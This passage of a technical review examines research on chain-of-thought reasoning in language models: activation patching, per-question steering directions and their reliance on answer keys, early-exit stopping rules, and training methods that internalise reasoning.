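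The paper's title refers to problems on which the chain went wrong. For all but six of Llama's 211 such problems, at least one patch produced the right answer. On average, 12.6% of the patches from an incorrect chain worked, a smaller share than for correct chains. A randomly chosen correct chain has a higher share than a randomly chosen incorrect one 82% of the time. Mehrafarin and colleagues infer that a failing chain often contains the information needed for the solution, but that this information does not determine its answer.

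Some of the paper's own examples suggest a simpler explanation. In one problem, Josh buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which raise the value of the house by 150%, and the task is to find his profit. Llama's chain arrived at $120,000. After a patch with the state for "increases", Llama replied that the repairs increased the value to $200,000 and the profit was $70,000, which is correct. But the patch was at layer 32, the last layer, so all it did was make "increases" the first word of the reply. The model then worked out the solution from the question, this time correctly.

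In another problem, a spring creates one jellyfish per second, and the question is how many five springs would create in four hours. The chain converted four hours to 144,000 seconds instead of 14,400, giving an answer of 720,000. The successful patch used the layer-1 state of a token in the word "jellyfish". After only one layer, a state can contain little more than the word and some of its context, and certainly not the solution. The patched run produced 5 × 60 × 60 × 4 = 72,000. Here too, the patch seems to have given the model a second attempt, in which it avoided the error.

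In another problem, James buys birthday candles for two sons, one aged 12 and the other four years younger. A pack of five costs $3, so he needs four packs and spends $12. The patched reply was just "12". The model may have calculated this, but 12 is also the older son's age and the most obvious number to copy from the question.

A model that gets a problem wrong in one chain will often get it right in another, and it has many chances to do so in 2,900 slightly different runs. These successes show that the model could produce the right answer, but not that the failed chain had already produced it. To test this, one could compare patches from the failed chain with patches from an unrelated problem's chain, or with random first words, and see whether the problem's own states lead to correct answers more often.

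### A direction for each question

Mehrafarin and Konstas turned the patching results into a method for changing the direct answer. They used 9,120 questions from 25 tasks: GSM8K, StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that require combining facts) and 23 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of problems chosen because language models found them difficult. As before, they patched every state of a question's chain into the direct run, this time at three late layers. They then separated the recovering states, which led to the right answer, from the failed ones. On average, 17% of the states recovered the answer for Llama and 28% for Qwen.

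For each question, they averaged its recovering states to get c⁺ and its failed states to get c⁻, then combined the two:

d = c⁺ − 0.5 c⁻

The two averages point in similar directions, about 27° apart in Llama, because states from one chain have a lot in common. Subtracting half of c⁻ reduces the common part and makes the difference more prominent. For example, if the averages were (4, 3) and (4, 1), d would be (2, 2.5). The averages differ only in the second number, which is smaller than the first in both averages but larger in d.

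They then turned the last state of the direct prompt, z, towards d, once, before the model wrote anything. If θ is the angle between the two, and ẑ and d̂ are the vectors z and d scaled to length 1, the new state is

‖z‖ × [sin((1 − t)θ) ẑ + sin(tθ) d̂] / sin θ

where ‖z‖ is the length of z and t says how far to turn. The main experiments use t = 1. The first term then disappears and the formula reduces to ‖z‖ d̂. So although this is a rotation, nothing of the original state's direction remains. In effect it is a patch with an averaged state, adjusted to the length of the state that it replaces.

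Averaged over the 25 tasks, Llama's accuracy rose from 46% to 85%, compared with 69% for a chain of thought. The replies averaged 19 tokens and the chains 197. Qwen's accuracy rose from 52% to 86%, compared with 77% for the chain. Llama's accuracy was 80% with c⁺ alone in place of d, and 9% with c⁻. Llama had no recovering state, and therefore no direction, for 4% of questions, which count as wrong in these averages. The last row of the table covers all 25 tasks.

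| Llama 3.1 8B | Direct | Chain of thought | Question's own direction | Tokens with own direction | Task's average direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 9% | 85% | 86% | 39 | 32% |
| Multistep Arithmetic | 0% | 66% | 82% | 55 | 48% |
| Boolean Expressions (true or false) | 58% | 84% | 100% | 3 | 54% |
| StrategyQA (true or false) | 64% | 75% | 87% | 9 | 45% |
| Logical Deduction, three objects | 51% | 74% | 87% | 14 | 45% |
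| Ruin Names (multiple choice) | 71% | 62% | 93% | 8 | 42% |
| Mean | 46% | 69% | 85% | 19 | 46% |

Mehrafarin and Konstas see this as evidence that, for most questions, a direction in the space of possible states leads the model to the right answer by a shorter route than writing out the chain. With this direction, the model wrote out the calculation on tasks that needed one, but left out the usual prose. On one GSM8K problem, it answered 121 without the direction; with it, the model added $21 and $50 and got the correct answer, $71. On tasks that need no working, it replied within a few tokens.

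### Who supplied the answer?

To decide which states belong in c⁺, the researchers compare each patched answer with the correct one, for the same question on which they later test the direction. They state this openly and use the directions to establish what is possible, not as a method for new questions. But using the correct answer this way affects what "recovering" means in the 85% result, as well as how useful that result is.

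When the correct answer to a question is "yes", the recovering states are by definition those that make the model output "yes". The failed states lead to "no" or to no readable answer. So d is the average of the states that produce "yes", minus half the average of those that do not. If the answer key had listed "no", the same chain and patches would have given a direction towards "no". Turning the state along d may therefore do much the same as steering a model towards "yes" or "no", with the experimenter choosing the correct side every time.

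Suppose we ask the model whether a coin tossed yesterday came up heads, when it has no information about the toss. Its chain considers both possibilities, and some of its states would make a direct run answer yes and others no. We look up the result, sort the states by whether they lead to the correct answer, build d from them and turn the prompt's last state towards it. The model now answers correctly, and repeating the procedure for other coins would work for nearly all of them. Directions built this way can therefore give high accuracy even if the states contain no information about which answer is correct.

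We can't tell from the accuracies alone how much of the improvement comes from this, but several results fit the explanation. With the directions, Llama scored 100% on Boolean Expressions, which asks whether a logical formula is true, in replies of three tokens, compared with 84% when it wrote out a chain. On Ruin Names, where the task is to pick the humorous misspelling of an artist's or film's name, it scored 93% with the directions, and 71% or below with either direct answers or chains. Mehrafarin and Konstas suggest that on such tasks the chain leads the model away from a good first impression. That may explain why chains do worse than direct answers there, but not why the directions beat direct answers by 22 points. Across all tasks, the directions gave the right answer on 64% of the questions that Llama had got wrong both with and without a chain, as we would expect if d carries the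 answer from the key.

The choice of layer supports the same conclusion. For Llama, the rotation took place at layer 29 of 32, so only three layers could still work on the new state. For Qwen, rotating towards c⁺ worked best at layer 27 of 28, which left one layer. Like a patch at the last layer, such a late change can pass on little more than the beginning of the reply, which is the whole answer to a yes/no or A-to-D question but only a starting point for a calculation.

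### What the averages leave over

Averaging the directions across a task's questions removes most of what is specific to each question. If the directions on yes-or-no tasks encode the answers, those towards yes and no should largely cancel out, and the average direction should be useless. If the directions on arithmetic tasks all push the model to write out steps, the average should still do so.

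Over the 25 tasks, the average directions left Llama's accuracy at 46% and lowered Qwen's slightly, from 52% to 50%. This was the most favourable case, because the researchers included the test questions in each average. Accuracy rose by more than ten percentage points in both models on only two tasks, GSM8K and Multistep Arithmetic, which both require written calculation. On GSM8K, it rose from 9% to 32% for Llama and from 20% to 44% for Qwen. On Multistep Arithmetic, it rose from almost zero to 48% for Llama and 44% for Qwen.

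The cancellation is only indirect evidence, because directions that encoded a separate method for each question would also lose their effect when averaged. Mehrafarin and Konstas conclude only that the directions are specific to their questions, which is true under either explanation. With Qwen, they also tried each task's average direction on the other tasks. Accuracy was lower than with the direct prompt in 465 of the 600 task pairs, and the average drop in those pairs was 18 points. There was therefore no sign of a general direction for solving problems.

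### What the controls cover

The appendices contain two controls, but both test a probe rather than the directions. The researchers trained a linear probe for each task to predict from a single state whether patching it would recover the answer. On new questions, its average AUROC was 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen. Since early states succeed more often, a probe could score well on a state using only its position in the chain. One control therefore gave every position a fixed random label. The other shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. Probes trained on these labels reached only 0.62 and 0.55 for Llama, so the real probe relied on more than position.

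Even then, the probe may not have detected whether a state leads to a right or wrong answer. A patched run that states no answer counts as failed, so a probe can score well by recognising states that produce no usable reply. In Qwen, nearly half of the patches on tasks with two possible answers succeeded, which suggests that most patches produced an answer and that most failures were wrong answers. Qwen's probes were also weakest on these tasks on average. On new questions, their AUROC was 0.64 for StrategyQA and 0.52, close to guessing, for Causal Judgement. The direction, which was built with the answer key, still raised Qwen's accuracy on Causal Judgement to 86%, compared with 56% for the direct answer and 55% for the chain.

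Other experiments in the appendices vary the rotation. Turning the state a quarter of the way towards d gave Llama only 54% accuracy, and turning it halfway gave 71%. Inserting d at anything from half to four times its normal length made little difference. Turning the state fully towards c⁺ at every token of the reply, instead of just once, reduced accuracy to 6% in both models. These tests establish that the direction of the state matters more than its length and that one change at the start is enough, but they don't show what the direction contains.

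One simple control for this would be to choose a wrong answer for each question, call the states that produce it "recovering", and build d by the same formula. If the model then gave the wrong answer about as reliably as it gave the right one before, the directions would carry whatever answer the experimenter had chosen. If the wrong answers were much harder to produce, the chain's states would contain something that favours the right one. Another test would be to swap directions between questions with the same answer. On true-or-false tasks, a direction from one question whose answer is "true" should work on another such question if it carries only the label. Mehrafarin and Konstas report neither test.

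This objection is weaker for the arithmetic results, because the replies contain calculations that lead to the answer. But the answer key is still used to select the GSM8K states, about a quarter of them, that happen to lead to a correct calculation.

### Triggering the reasoning without an answer key

A fairer test applies the same intervention to every question and uses no answers from the test set. *Uncovering Latent Chain of Thought Vectors in Language Models* (2024) describes an early version. It computes the model's average hidden states under prompts to think step by step and under prompts to answer immediately, then steers the model along the difference between the two averages.

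In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) used a more selective method based on a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rewrite each hidden state as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. They used 1,000 GSM8K training problems to find features that are more active under a step-by-step prompt than under a direct one, and kept those whose activation improved the results. They then told the model to answer new questions directly, and strengthened a selected feature only at the first step of generation.

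| Llama 3.1 8B | Direct | Direct, feature strengthened | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K accuracy | 24.5% | 73.3% | 79.3% |
| GSM8K tokens | 17 | 83 | 234 |
| Logical Deduction accuracy | 50.8% | 61.6% | 77.2% |
| GPQA-Diamond accuracy | 28.7% | 28.2% | 20.7% |

On GSM8K, He and colleagues produced about nine-tenths of the chain's gain by strengthening a single feature, which can't have carried the answers because it is the same for all problems. In one example, the most probable first tokens were originally a dollar sign and numbers such as 16 and 12. Strengthening the feature made "Let", the usual opening of an explanation, the most probable. These results are the clearest support for the idea that the early states in the patching experiments worked mainly by starting the model's reasoning. Most of the effect disappeared when the feature was strengthened one step later.

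The older method of subtracting average states did nearly as well for Llama on GSM8K (68.4%) but barely raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy, from 34.5% to 34.6%. Strengthening features brought Qwen3-4B to 60.0%, close to the 61.1% it reached with chain of thought.

On Logical Deduction with three objects, the shared feature improved Llama's score by only 11 points. Mehrafarin and Konstas gained 36 points on the same task, from almost the same starting point, with directions built for each question. The two methods differ in several ways, including the layer, so the 25-point gap doesn't measure how much the answer key contributed. But the answer key may explain part of the gap, because a direction can encode the correct letter on a multiple-choice task like this one. On GSM8K, where a direction is less able to encode the answer, the shared feature came much closer to the per-question directions.

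Adding the same vector for every question helps little when the model is already reasoning. In *CoT Vectors*, Wu, Cai and colleagues (2025) averaged how a chain changes the hidden states at the answer tokens, then added that average while models were writing their chains. Accuracy rose by 2.4 points for one model and 1.1 for the other, and adding the vector at many layers brought no gain. The vectors did worst in the middle layers, where Wu and colleagues found that the states vary most between questions, so an average represents none of them well.

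### Finding the direction in advance

The 19 tokens that Llama needed with a question's own direction don't include the computation used to find that direction. The model must first write the whole chain, then rerun the direct prompt with each of the chain's states patched in, about 185 times per question for each layer tested. Across all the questions, that was 1.77 million patched runs per layer.

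A usable method would have to predict the direction from the prompt. Mehrafarin and Konstas first tried a regression model, but accuracy stayed at the level of the direct prompt. The failure may be specific to this predictor. But if a direction on a multiple-choice question mostly encodes the correct letter, predicting it from the prompt is as hard as answering the question. Mehrafarin and Konstas propose training models on the directions they have collected, but have not yet tried this. Directions from arithmetic problems would probably be more useful for such training, since part of what they contain is shared between questions and remains after averaging.

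## How much reasoning can be skipped by reading the signal and stopping?

In early exit, software reads a signal while the model is writing and ends the reasoning once the signal is strong enough. Unlike the directions of Mehrafarin and Konstas, this doesn't require a complete chain for each new question.

### From a probe to a stopping rule

To build an early-exit rule, a developer collects complete chains, trains a probe on them, compares the probe's confidence with its accuracy on other questions, and chooses a confidence threshold. The software then computes the probe's confidence after each step of a new chain and stops the model the first time that confidence exceeds the threshold.

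The risk of stopping early depends on what the probe predicts. Boppana and colleagues predict the model's own final answer, so stopping at 95% confidence should usually preserve that answer, right or wrong. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, predict whether the answer the chain has just reached is correct. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, predict whether stopping is safe, and they also count a stop as safe if the full chain would have ended in a wrong answer. For two Qwen3 models on math, predicting safety saved 4 to 10 percentage points more tokens than predicting correctness, though it saved less in three of their 15 combinations of model and task.

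A probe is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 90% of the time when its confidence is 0.9. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts the predictions into bins by confidence:

ECE = Σ (share of predictions in the bin) × | accuracy in the bin − mean confidence in the bin |

Suppose a probe assigns a 0.9 probability of being correct to 60 answers, of which 85% are correct, and 0.6 to another 40, of which 55% are correct. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.05. A low ECE doesn't make a probe useful for deciding when to stop. If 77% of answers are correct, a probe that always outputs 0.77 has an ECE of zero, but it gives correct and incorrect answers the same score.

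Good calibration over all the answers in a chain also doesn't guarantee good results when the rule stops at the first answer above the threshold, because repeated checks give wrong answers several chances to pass. If a chain goes through ten wrong answers and each has an independent 3% chance of exceeding the threshold, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. Running the complete stopping rule on held-out questions is therefore a safer way to choose the threshold.

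After stopping the chain, the software can get the answer in three ways. It can read the answer from the probe, which uses no tokens but requires a fixed list of options. It can ask the model, which works for any kind of answer but uses tokens and can fail in all the ways that forced answering does. If the chain has already stated an answer, the software can return that one.

### What hidden-state probes save

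The last column gives accuracy relative to the full chain, so a model that scored 90% with the full chain and kept 97% of that accuracy would score about 87% when stopped early.

| Model and task | When the rule stops | Tokens saved | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | Probe names an answer at 95% confidence | 68% | 97% |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | Probe names an answer at 80% confidence | 50% | 97% |
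| Llama 8B distilled from R1, MATH | Probe rates a stated answer above 0.85 | 24% | 99.5% |
| Llama 8B distilled from R1, MATH | Probe rates a stated answer above 0.9 | 19% | 100% |

In the abstract, Boppana and colleagues report savings of up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond "with similar accuracy", but they give no thresholds. These figures probably come from other points on the same curves, with a lower threshold on MMLU and a stricter one on GPQA-Diamond. The table is more informative because it gives a threshold and an accuracy for each figure. The GPQA result is still imprecise, since a 3% loss on 157 test questions is fewer than five answers. The MMLU result would be easier to interpret alongside R1's accuracy with no chain of thought, because when the answer is available from the start, switching the reasoning off would save at least as much.

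Zhang and colleagues split chains wherever words such as "wait" or "double-check" signalled a new attempt. Another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, found the answer in each part and judged whether it was correct. The probe estimated the same thing from the last-layer hidden state at the end of the part. Stopping once this estimate reached 0.8 gave 87.4% accuracy, compared with about 82.5% for stopping after a fixed number of answers and using a similar number of tokens. The probe therefore identifies good stopping points for individual questions. But the researchers chose the threshold using the test results, and they relied on Gemini to locate the answers. A working system would have to detect for itself when the chain had reached an answer.

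They also report that the probe can predict correctness before the answer appears. Its accuracy was 79% at the end of a part, just above the null baseline of about 77%, and about 65% a tenth of the way through, which is below the baseline. The AUROC of 0.84 at the end is much better evidence of a real signal.

Scalena and colleagues stopped the model once their probe had detected a settled answer for k sentences in a row, then forced it to answer. On MATH-500, k = 1 saved 39% of the tokens and kept 89% of the accuracy, while k = 5 saved 26% and kept 98%. With k = 2, the same probe saved 25% on AIME 2025, 35% on GPQA-Diamond and only 6% on ZebraLogic, where accuracy fell from 97% to 86%.

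The current version of the paper gives two figures for how much reasoning can be skipped, up to 55% in the abstract and up to 35% in the conclusion. The lower one matches the GPQA-Diamond result, and the higher one may come from a different model. Neither should be taken as typical. The loss of accuracy on ZebraLogic was also not "negligible". The probe always beat cutting each chain at a fixed percentage of its length, but that baseline can't be used in practice because the length is unknown until the chain ends.

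### Deciding after five tokens

Xu and colleagues used their probe to decide whether the model should reason at all. They let it write five tokens, converted the probe's probabilities for 20 possible answer tokens into a normalised entropy, and switched off the model's thinking mode if the value at any of these positions was below a threshold:

normalised entropy = −(Σ pᵢ log pᵢ) / log 20

The value is 0 when the probe is certain and 1 when all 20 answers are equally likely. A threshold of 0.1 requires the leading answer to have a probability of at least about 0.91. The probe's answer only triggers the switch, and the model then answers the question directly.

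| Questions on which the model skipped its chain | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GPQA | Parity | Mean of 12 tasks | Change in mean accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, threshold 0.1 | 16.2% | 12.4% | 1.2% | 0% | 2.8% | −0.03 |
| Qwen3-32B, threshold 0.2 | 28.8% | 20.2% | 3.2% | 0% | 6.2% | −0.37 |
| 7B model trained on the tasks, threshold 0.1 | 40.2% | 30.4% | 7% | 0% | 13.3% | −0.47 |
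| 7B model trained on the tasks, threshold 0.2 | 65% | 45% | 12% | 0% | 21.6% | −1.42 |

The probe does seem to select suitable questions for skipping the chain. Without a chain, Qwen3-32B loses 4.7 points on CommonsenseQA and 12.6 on MMLU. Skipping the chain on a random 16.2% of CommonsenseQA questions and 12.4% of MMLU questions would therefore lower those scores by about 0.8 and 1.6 points, and the mean over 12 tasks by 0.19 points. The observed drop in the mean was 0.03 points.

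But the gain is small. The percentages are shares of questions rather than tokens, and the skipped questions probably had shorter chains than most, so the method may save less than 2.8% of tokens. Xu and colleagues present it as a proof of concept.

### Stopping without a probe

Other exit rules need no access to hidden states. DEER prompts the model for a trial answer at words such as "Wait" that mark a change of direction in the chain, and stops if the model assigns that answer a high enough probability. DynaSor prompts for trial answers at regular intervals and stops when they agree. *TERMINATOR* (2026) required eight matching answers in a row when it tested DynaSor.

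An example from Dong and colleagues shows why the required number of matches matters. Darrell's and Allen's ages are in the ratio 7 to 11 and add up to 162, and the task is to find Allen's age in ten years. Qwen3-32B reached the correct answer, 109, after reasoning for 1,060 tokens.

| Reasoning tokens so far | 0 | 128 | 256 | 384 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial answer | 99 | 99 | 112 | 119 | 109 | 109 | 109 |

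A rule that required two matching answers would have stopped after 128 tokens and returned 99, Allen's present age. A rule that required three would have stopped at token 1,024, saving 36 tokens of reasoning, but its seven trial answers would have used up most of that saving.

*Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison, testing ten methods on the same recorded chains from five models. The table shows mean accuracy on five math and science benchmarks. EntroCut stops when the model's uncertainty, measured as entropy, is low, and Answer Convergence stops when trial answers stabilise. Thought Calibration uses probes on hidden states, and TERMINATOR uses an extra transformer layer trained to recognise a good exit point.

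| Mean accuracy | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3-8B distilled from R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 38.1% | 51.3% | 26.9% |
| Full reasoning | 82.4% | 82.1% | 76.6% |
| DEER | 77.3% | 74.0% | 72.7% |
| EntroCut | 77.3% | 74.1% | 71.4% |
| Answer Convergence | 74.1% | 72.1% | 72.1% |
| DynaSor | 70.9% | 59.9% | 62.8% |
| Thought Calibration | 66.1% | 51.9% | 55.3% |
| TERMINATOR | 45.0% | 63.3% | 28.6% |
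| Best stopping point, chosen with the answer key | 89.4% | 89.1% | 85.3% |

These losses are much larger than those reported in most papers that propose a single method. The two methods that use hidden states did worst overall, but Nguyen and colleagues had to retrain them and used only competition mathematics, so their low scores may partly reflect that training. A method called Statistical Early Exit stayed close to the accuracy of full reasoning but saved few tokens.

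The last row overstates the promise of early exit because a question counts as solved if any of 12 stopping points gives the right answer. Lucky guesses therefore count, as they did in the patching results.

For most methods, the most common failure was stopping too early. But continuing to reason after reaching a correct answer can also lead to a wrong one. After the R1-distilled Qwen3-8B model made a correct attempt, fewer than 2% of its later attempts were wrong on AIME and MATH-500, but about 21% were wrong on HaluEval, a test of factual accuracy.

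### Reasoning that moves into the answer

As Ehab and colleagues also found, ending the thinking section doesn't always end the reasoning. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, inserted an end-of-thinking marker at the points chosen by DEER and DynaSor. Sometimes the model carried on reasoning in its answer and later wrote a second marker. With DEER, this happened in 33.9% of QwQ-32B's responses and 16.3% of those from a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, but in only 1.3% of Qwen3-14B's. The affected answers were usually more than twice as long as the others. Counting only the tokens in the thinking section would miss these extra tokens.

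Some of the extra reasoning is useful. Koh and colleagues increased the model's attention to the inserted marker, which mostly stopped it from continuing to reason. On the MATH problems where the distilled model had continued reasoning before this change, accuracy fell from 91.9% to 79.8%. On the other problems, it rose from 86.3% to 89.5%.

### The cost of 1,000 questions

Dong and colleagues compare early exit with cutting every chain at the same number of tokens. For early exit, they elicit trial answers at up to 14 points and use a learned rule that combines eight features, including the model's confidence and how long the answer has stayed the same. They tune both methods so that, with 95% confidence, stopping early loses no more than 5% of all questions. A question counts as lost if the model answers it correctly only with the full chain.

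We can use their results to estimate how many tokens Qwen3-32B would use on 1,000 questions, half of them like GSM8K and half like MMLU-Pro. Full reasoning takes about 937 tokens per question in the first half and 2,111 in the second. That totals 1.52 million tokens and gives about 896 correct answers. The savings below assume the operator tunes each method separately for each half. They account for the trial answers and, in the last two rows, for resending the unfinished chain to the model for each request.

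| Output tokens saved, or their equivalent in cost | Learned rule | Fixed token limit | Better method for each half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reusing earlier text is free | 440,000 (29%) | 510,000 (33%) | 589,000 (39%) |
| Earlier text costs 2.5% of the output price | 264,000 (17%) | 497,000 (33%) | 552,000 (36%) |
| Earlier text costs 25% of the output price | 0 | 380,000 (25%) | 380,000 (25%) |

The learned rule gives about 28 fewer correct answers than full reasoning, or one more error for every 16,000 tokens saved in the first row. The fixed limit gives at most about 34 fewer. When reuse adds no tokens, the trial answers use at most 29,000 tokens, because each stops after about five. If each ran to the 48-token limit, they could use up to 300,000, roughly two-thirds of what the rule would otherwise save.

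The learned rule saves 50.6% on GSM8K, compared with 33.6% for the fixed limit, but it saves 19.2% on MMLU-Pro, where the fixed limit saves 33.4%. An operator would not know in advance which does better, but choosing between them using calibration questions would still save about 37% overall if reuse adds no overhead.

A fixed limit does well on MMLU-Pro partly because the model gets many of those questions wrong even with a full chain. Cutting those chains short saves tokens without lowering accuracy. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) targets this saving directly with a rule that can stop reasoning on questions the model seems unlikely to solve.

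Across the 15 combinations of model and task, the fixed limit saved 20.5% on average and the learned rule saved 22.7%. Rules based on a single signal, such as confidence or agreement, saved less than the fixed limit in 13 of the 15 combinations. Many papers compare early exit only with full reasoning, which makes it easy to credit a complicated rule with savings that a token limit would also have achieved.

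A hidden-state probe has an advantage because it needs a trial answer only when it stops. Dong and colleagues tested a linear probe on Qwen3-8B. On MATH-500 it saved 14.1%, compared with 25.2% for the learned rule and 13.7% for the fixed limit. When earlier text cost a quarter of the output price, the probe saved 9.5%, the fixed limit saved 7.1%, and the learned rule saved nothing. On MMLU-Pro, the fixed limit beat the probe at both prices. An attention probe might do better than this linear one, which used only one hidden state.

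### New tasks and open-ended answers

A threshold that works on one task can fail badly on another. Dong and colleagues tuned rules on one benchmark and applied them unchanged to others. The learned rule and the fixed token limit each exceeded the 5% limit on losses in 18 of 44 cases, usually because the rule was tuned on a task with short chains and applied to one with long chains. With Qwen3-8B, rules tuned on GSM8K lost about 22% of the questions on MATH-500.

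Retuning the rules on the new task brought losses back under the limit, but this requires labelled questions. Even a rule that loses no test questions must be tested on at least 59 to pass at this confidence level, because 0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05 only when n ≥ 59.

Probes also tend to lose their calibration before they lose the ability to rank answers. When Zhang and colleagues tested a probe trained on MATH on the harder AIME problems, its AUROC was 0.76, compared with 0.80 for a probe trained on AIME. But its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.28, compared with 0.10, so a score of 0.9 no longer meant a 90% chance of being correct. This is probably because 77% of the answers within the MATH chains were correct, but only 35% of those within the AIME chains were.

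Open-ended tasks are harder still. They rule out probes that choose from a fixed list, and the model's confidence in the beginning of a long answer may be uninformative. In the programming problems that Nguyen and colleagues used, the first 20 tokens of a solution are often just imports and a function declaration, which the model can write confidently before it has solved the problem. They therefore allowed trial answers of 100 tokens, but Qwen3.5-9B's score still dropped from 53.0% with full reasoning to 44.5% with DEER. They left out methods that check whether successive answers agree, because each check would require a complete program. An essay or a research plan may have no single answer for a probe to detect.

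### Shortening the ending or avoiding the work

In mathematics, most of the savings come from skipping text that follows a settled answer. Zhang and colleagues' rule can stop only once the chain has stated an answer, and Scalena and colleagues train their probe to signal a stop only at the commitment boundary. The model therefore still writes the reasoning that leads to the answer and skips some of the checking. Nguyen and colleagues examined a small sample of chains that rules had stopped too early. In most of them, the correct result first appeared in the text near the point where stopping would have become safe. These savings are therefore poor evidence that the answer was available long before the model wrote it.

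On MMLU and CommonsenseQA, stopping near the beginning avoids most of the chain. But the model could have answered most of these questions directly, so the probe helps by identifying them. Neither kind of saving shows that a probe can replace intermediate calculation steps that the model has not yet done.

Even when the answer stays correct, a shorter chain may explain it less well. Nguyen and colleagues had another language model score how well the reasoning supported each correct answer. Shortened reasoning scored lower than full reasoning in 63 of 64 comparisons, so it gives a person less help in checking the answer.

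## Can training let a model answer with less written reasoning?

Telling Llama to stop and answer worked poorly, so Afzal and colleagues suggested supervised learning on concise chains or reinforcement learning that rewards brevity. Their success probe would indicate where a chain could end early. The potential gain is large because, in their balanced samples, Llama solved 33% of the Cn-k12 problems and 37% of the Olympiad problems only when it wrote a chain.

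Training a model to answer with less written reasoning could work in two ways. It could teach the model to output an answer it already computes, or it could teach the model a computation it did not perform before. In both cases the model would need less text, so we can't tell them apart by accuracy alone.

### A test that separates the two

The experimenter would test one model before and after training, using the same questions both times and keeping them out of the training data. One measurement is the model's accuracy when the experimenter pre-fills the start of its answer. The other is how well probes can decode the answer and the intermediate results from the hidden states before the answer begins. Each version of the model needs its own probes, because training can move information to other directions or positions.

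| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Probes find the answer, but direct answers are wrong | Direct answers are right, and probes find about as much as before |
| New computation | Probes find neither the answer nor the intermediate results | Direct answers are right, and probes find both |
| Shortcut | Direct answers are wrong | Direct answers are right, but stay the same when an edit changes the correct answer |

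A second copy of the model, trained only on questions and answers, would be a useful control. If the model already had the answers and only needed to learn to state them, this simpler training should be enough.

### Deleting the chain from the left

Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, first train a model to write full chains, then gradually delete the chains from its training data. Let x be the question, z₁ to zₘ the tokens of the chain, and y the answer. At training step t, the model minimises

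−log P(y, zₛ₊₁, …, zₘ | x), where s = ⌊Δt / T⌋

T is the number of training steps per epoch (one pass through the data), and Δ is the number of tokens to delete per epoch. Once s reaches m, only the answer is left.

In the egg problem, the chain has 15 tokens if we count each number and symbol as one. With Δ = 5, the training target shrinks by one equation per epoch.

| Epochs completed | What the model must write after the question |
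|---|---|
| 0 | 16 − 3 = 13, 13 − 4 = 9, 9 × 2 = 18, answer 18 |
| 1 | 13 − 4 = 9, 9 × 2 = 18, answer 18 |
| 2 | 9 × 2 = 18, answer 18 |
| 3 | answer 18 |

After one epoch, the model has to begin with 13, so it must do the first subtraction before it writes anything. After two epochs, it has to begin with 9, which requires both subtractions, and after three, it must do all three operations first. Each stage adds only one operation to what the model must do internally.

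Abrupt changes of target made training unstable, so Deng and colleagues reset the optimiser, which keeps running statistics about past updates, whenever they deleted another token. About 2% of the time, they also deleted a few extra tokens so that the model practised for the next stage. On seven-digit multiplication, accuracy fell if they left out either measure, deleted tokens from the right, or deleted 16 tokens per epoch instead of 8.

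### Learning to multiply without writing

The strongest results are for multiplication. Deng and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 117 million parameters, to multiply two nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy and no written steps. With a full chain of 246 tokens, it reached 100% but took 11 times as long. When it was trained on the answers alone, it got none right, even with 808,000 examples. Because training on answers alone didn't bring out an existing ability, the model that works without written steps seems to have learned a new computation.

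In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) examined what a model learns when its written reasoning is gradually deleted during training. They trained a two-layer transformer on four-digit multiplication, and it reached 100% accuracy with gradual deletion but less than 1% with direct training. Each digit of a product depends on a running total of digit products and carries. For 12 × 34, the units are 2 × 4 = 8. The tens are 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, which leaves 0 and carries 1. The hundreds are 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, giving 408.

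Linear probes recovered the running totals much more accurately from the model trained by deletion than from the directly trained one. In the model trained by deletion, the first layer multiplies pairs of digits and stores the products at various token positions, and the second layer collects the products needed for each digit of the answer. Bai and colleagues also trained a model to do the task without a chain by adding a loss for predicting the running totals. The written steps may therefore matter mainly because the model learns from them which intermediate values to compute.

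Multiplication is a favourable case, though, because the digit products don't depend on one another. A model can compute them in parallel, so the limit on sequential computation matters less.

### Hidden states in place of words

Gradual deletion leaves the model with a single pass before it answers. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, restore some of the sequential computation without the text. Their method, Coconut, feeds the last layer's hidden state at the current position back in as the next input, in place of a token's vector. Intermediate results therefore return to the first layer, as they would if written out, without the model having to choose a word for them.

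Coconut's training also removes one reasoning step per stage, but replaces it with hidden vectors. It uses two vectors per step on GSM8K, so in the first stage the egg problem is followed by two vectors, then "13 − 4 = 9, 9 × 2 = 18" and the answer. In the third stage, it is followed by six vectors and then the answer. The loss covers only the remaining text, so the first two vectors are trained to help the model predict that text and don't have to encode 13, the result of the step they replaced.

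CODI, from Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, replaces the stages with a single round of training in which one model has two tasks. As the teacher, it learns to write the chain and the answer. As the student, it produces six hidden vectors and then the answer. The training loss is

L = α L_teacher + β L_student + γ L_match

The first two terms are ordinary text-prediction losses. The third is the average absolute difference, across all layers, between the teacher's and the student's hidden states at the colon in "The answer is:". This third term adjusts only the student.

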